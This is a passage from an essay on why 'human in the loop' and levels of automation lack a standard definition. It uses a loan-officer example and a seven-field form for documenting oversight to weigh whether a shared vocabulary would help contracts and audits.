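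The board recommended that the department stop debating levels. It said designers should instead decide explicitly which functions to give the computer and which to give people, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and allow the division to change during the mission. They should also weigh the trade-offs of each choice. A more automated vehicle might perform better in familiar situations but worse in unexpected ones, or need more staff to coordinate it.

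Manheim and Homewood make the related criticism that levels are usually based on a single loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with people either inside or outside it. They argue that most of the known failures occur in orienting, which means making sense of what one sees. The loan officer has full authority to decide and act, but could still go wrong because the software selects what appears on the screen.

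These are good reasons not to rely on a level alone, but they don't explain the lack of a standard very well. Committees went on publishing levels for cars in 2014, AI in 2022 and excavators in 2025, and one can define an approval gate without any scale.

Vendors can benefit from a term that covers both careful review and hurried approval. Manheim and Homewood warn that without documentation, claims of oversight look the same as "safety-washing", meaning false reassurance about safety. But the idea that vendors have kept the term loose is only an inference. A vendor whose product does wait for approval would gain from a precise term, because customers could tell it apart from a product that doesn't.

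People who know the existing vocabulary often write their own. ORNL cites J3016, ISO/IEC 22989 and a software project's blog post for its scale of human-machine tasks, but doesn't adopt the levels of any of them. Fraunhofer's catalogue adapts its levels from a 2016 conference paper but renames the highest, "complete autonomy", as "human-out-of-the-loop".

Attempts to clear up the confusion can add to it. Manheim and Homewood separate "control", which prevents failures before or during operation, from "oversight", which mostly reviews them afterwards or sets policy. A person who stops a bad decision just in time is therefore exercising control, even if oversight prompted the intervention. Gaube and colleagues call the same action real-time oversight, and Baum and Laux call it synchronous correction. Each scheme is reasonable, but a reader who combined all three would be more confused than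 before. Manheim and Homewood seem aware of this risk, since they cite a well-known web comic about how new standards multiply.

### Whether a single vocabulary would help

One argument against a single vocabulary is that engineers and users need different things from it. Flemisch and colleagues find levels of automation very valuable to engineers but not clear enough for users, who experience a system as a set of modes and can only keep track of a few. An engineer may need to distinguish ten arrangements, while a loan officer mainly needs to know whether a letter will go out if they do nothing.

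A standard label could also make weak oversight look respectable. If "human in the loop" officially meant an approval gate, the lender could get a certificate for the officer's 200 decisions without giving the officer more time for each one. Manheim and Homewood already complain that a human whose job is to approve a predetermined result provides only "a veneer of human oversight". Baum and Laux acknowledge that their categories clarify a system's structure but don't guarantee that it meets any requirement.

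Translation also makes a common vocabulary harder to form. Ho-Dac and Martinez, writing in French, call the AI Act's human oversight *contrôle humain*. Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight would be hard to preserve in French, and a European standard has to work in French as well as English.

One argument for standard definitions is that contracts and audits need them. If a bank's contract promises "a human in the loop" and the software refuses 300 people overnight, the two sides may end up in court over what the phrase meant. An auditor can't compare ten lenders if each uses the phrase differently. Baum and Laux add that the criteria for good oversight depend on the person's position in the process. For an approval step, an auditor would check whether it can be bypassed, but for a stop switch, whether it works in time.

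For a contract, the two parties only have to agree with each other. Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven fields for documenting each method of supervision. The bank could ask the seller to fill it in, and the entry for the loan officer might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Name | Manual decision on referred applications |
| Timing and type | During operation; human control |
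| Risks addressed | Refusing a borderline applicant who could repay; lending to one who couldn't |
| Human involvement | One officer approves or refuses each application, and nothing goes out before that |
| Conditions for it to work | No more than 200 referrals a day; 2.4 minutes is enough for each |
| How it can fail | The officer copies the recommendation; applications pile up when the officer is away |
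| Review | A monthly check of how often the officer disagrees, and whether the officer was right |

None of the entries uses the word "loop". The claim that 2.4 minutes is enough is now in writing, where the bank can challenge it.

An auditor comparing many lenders needs more than this, because each lender could still describe its arrangements in its own words. The shared vocabulary could be quite small, though. It would need terms for what the decision is, whether it takes effect if nobody responds, and how long a person has to change it. Committees could agree on those terms without first settling what "autonomy" means or how many levels it has. They would still need separate rules, probably different ones for loans and for weapons, on how much time and training a person needs to do the job properly.
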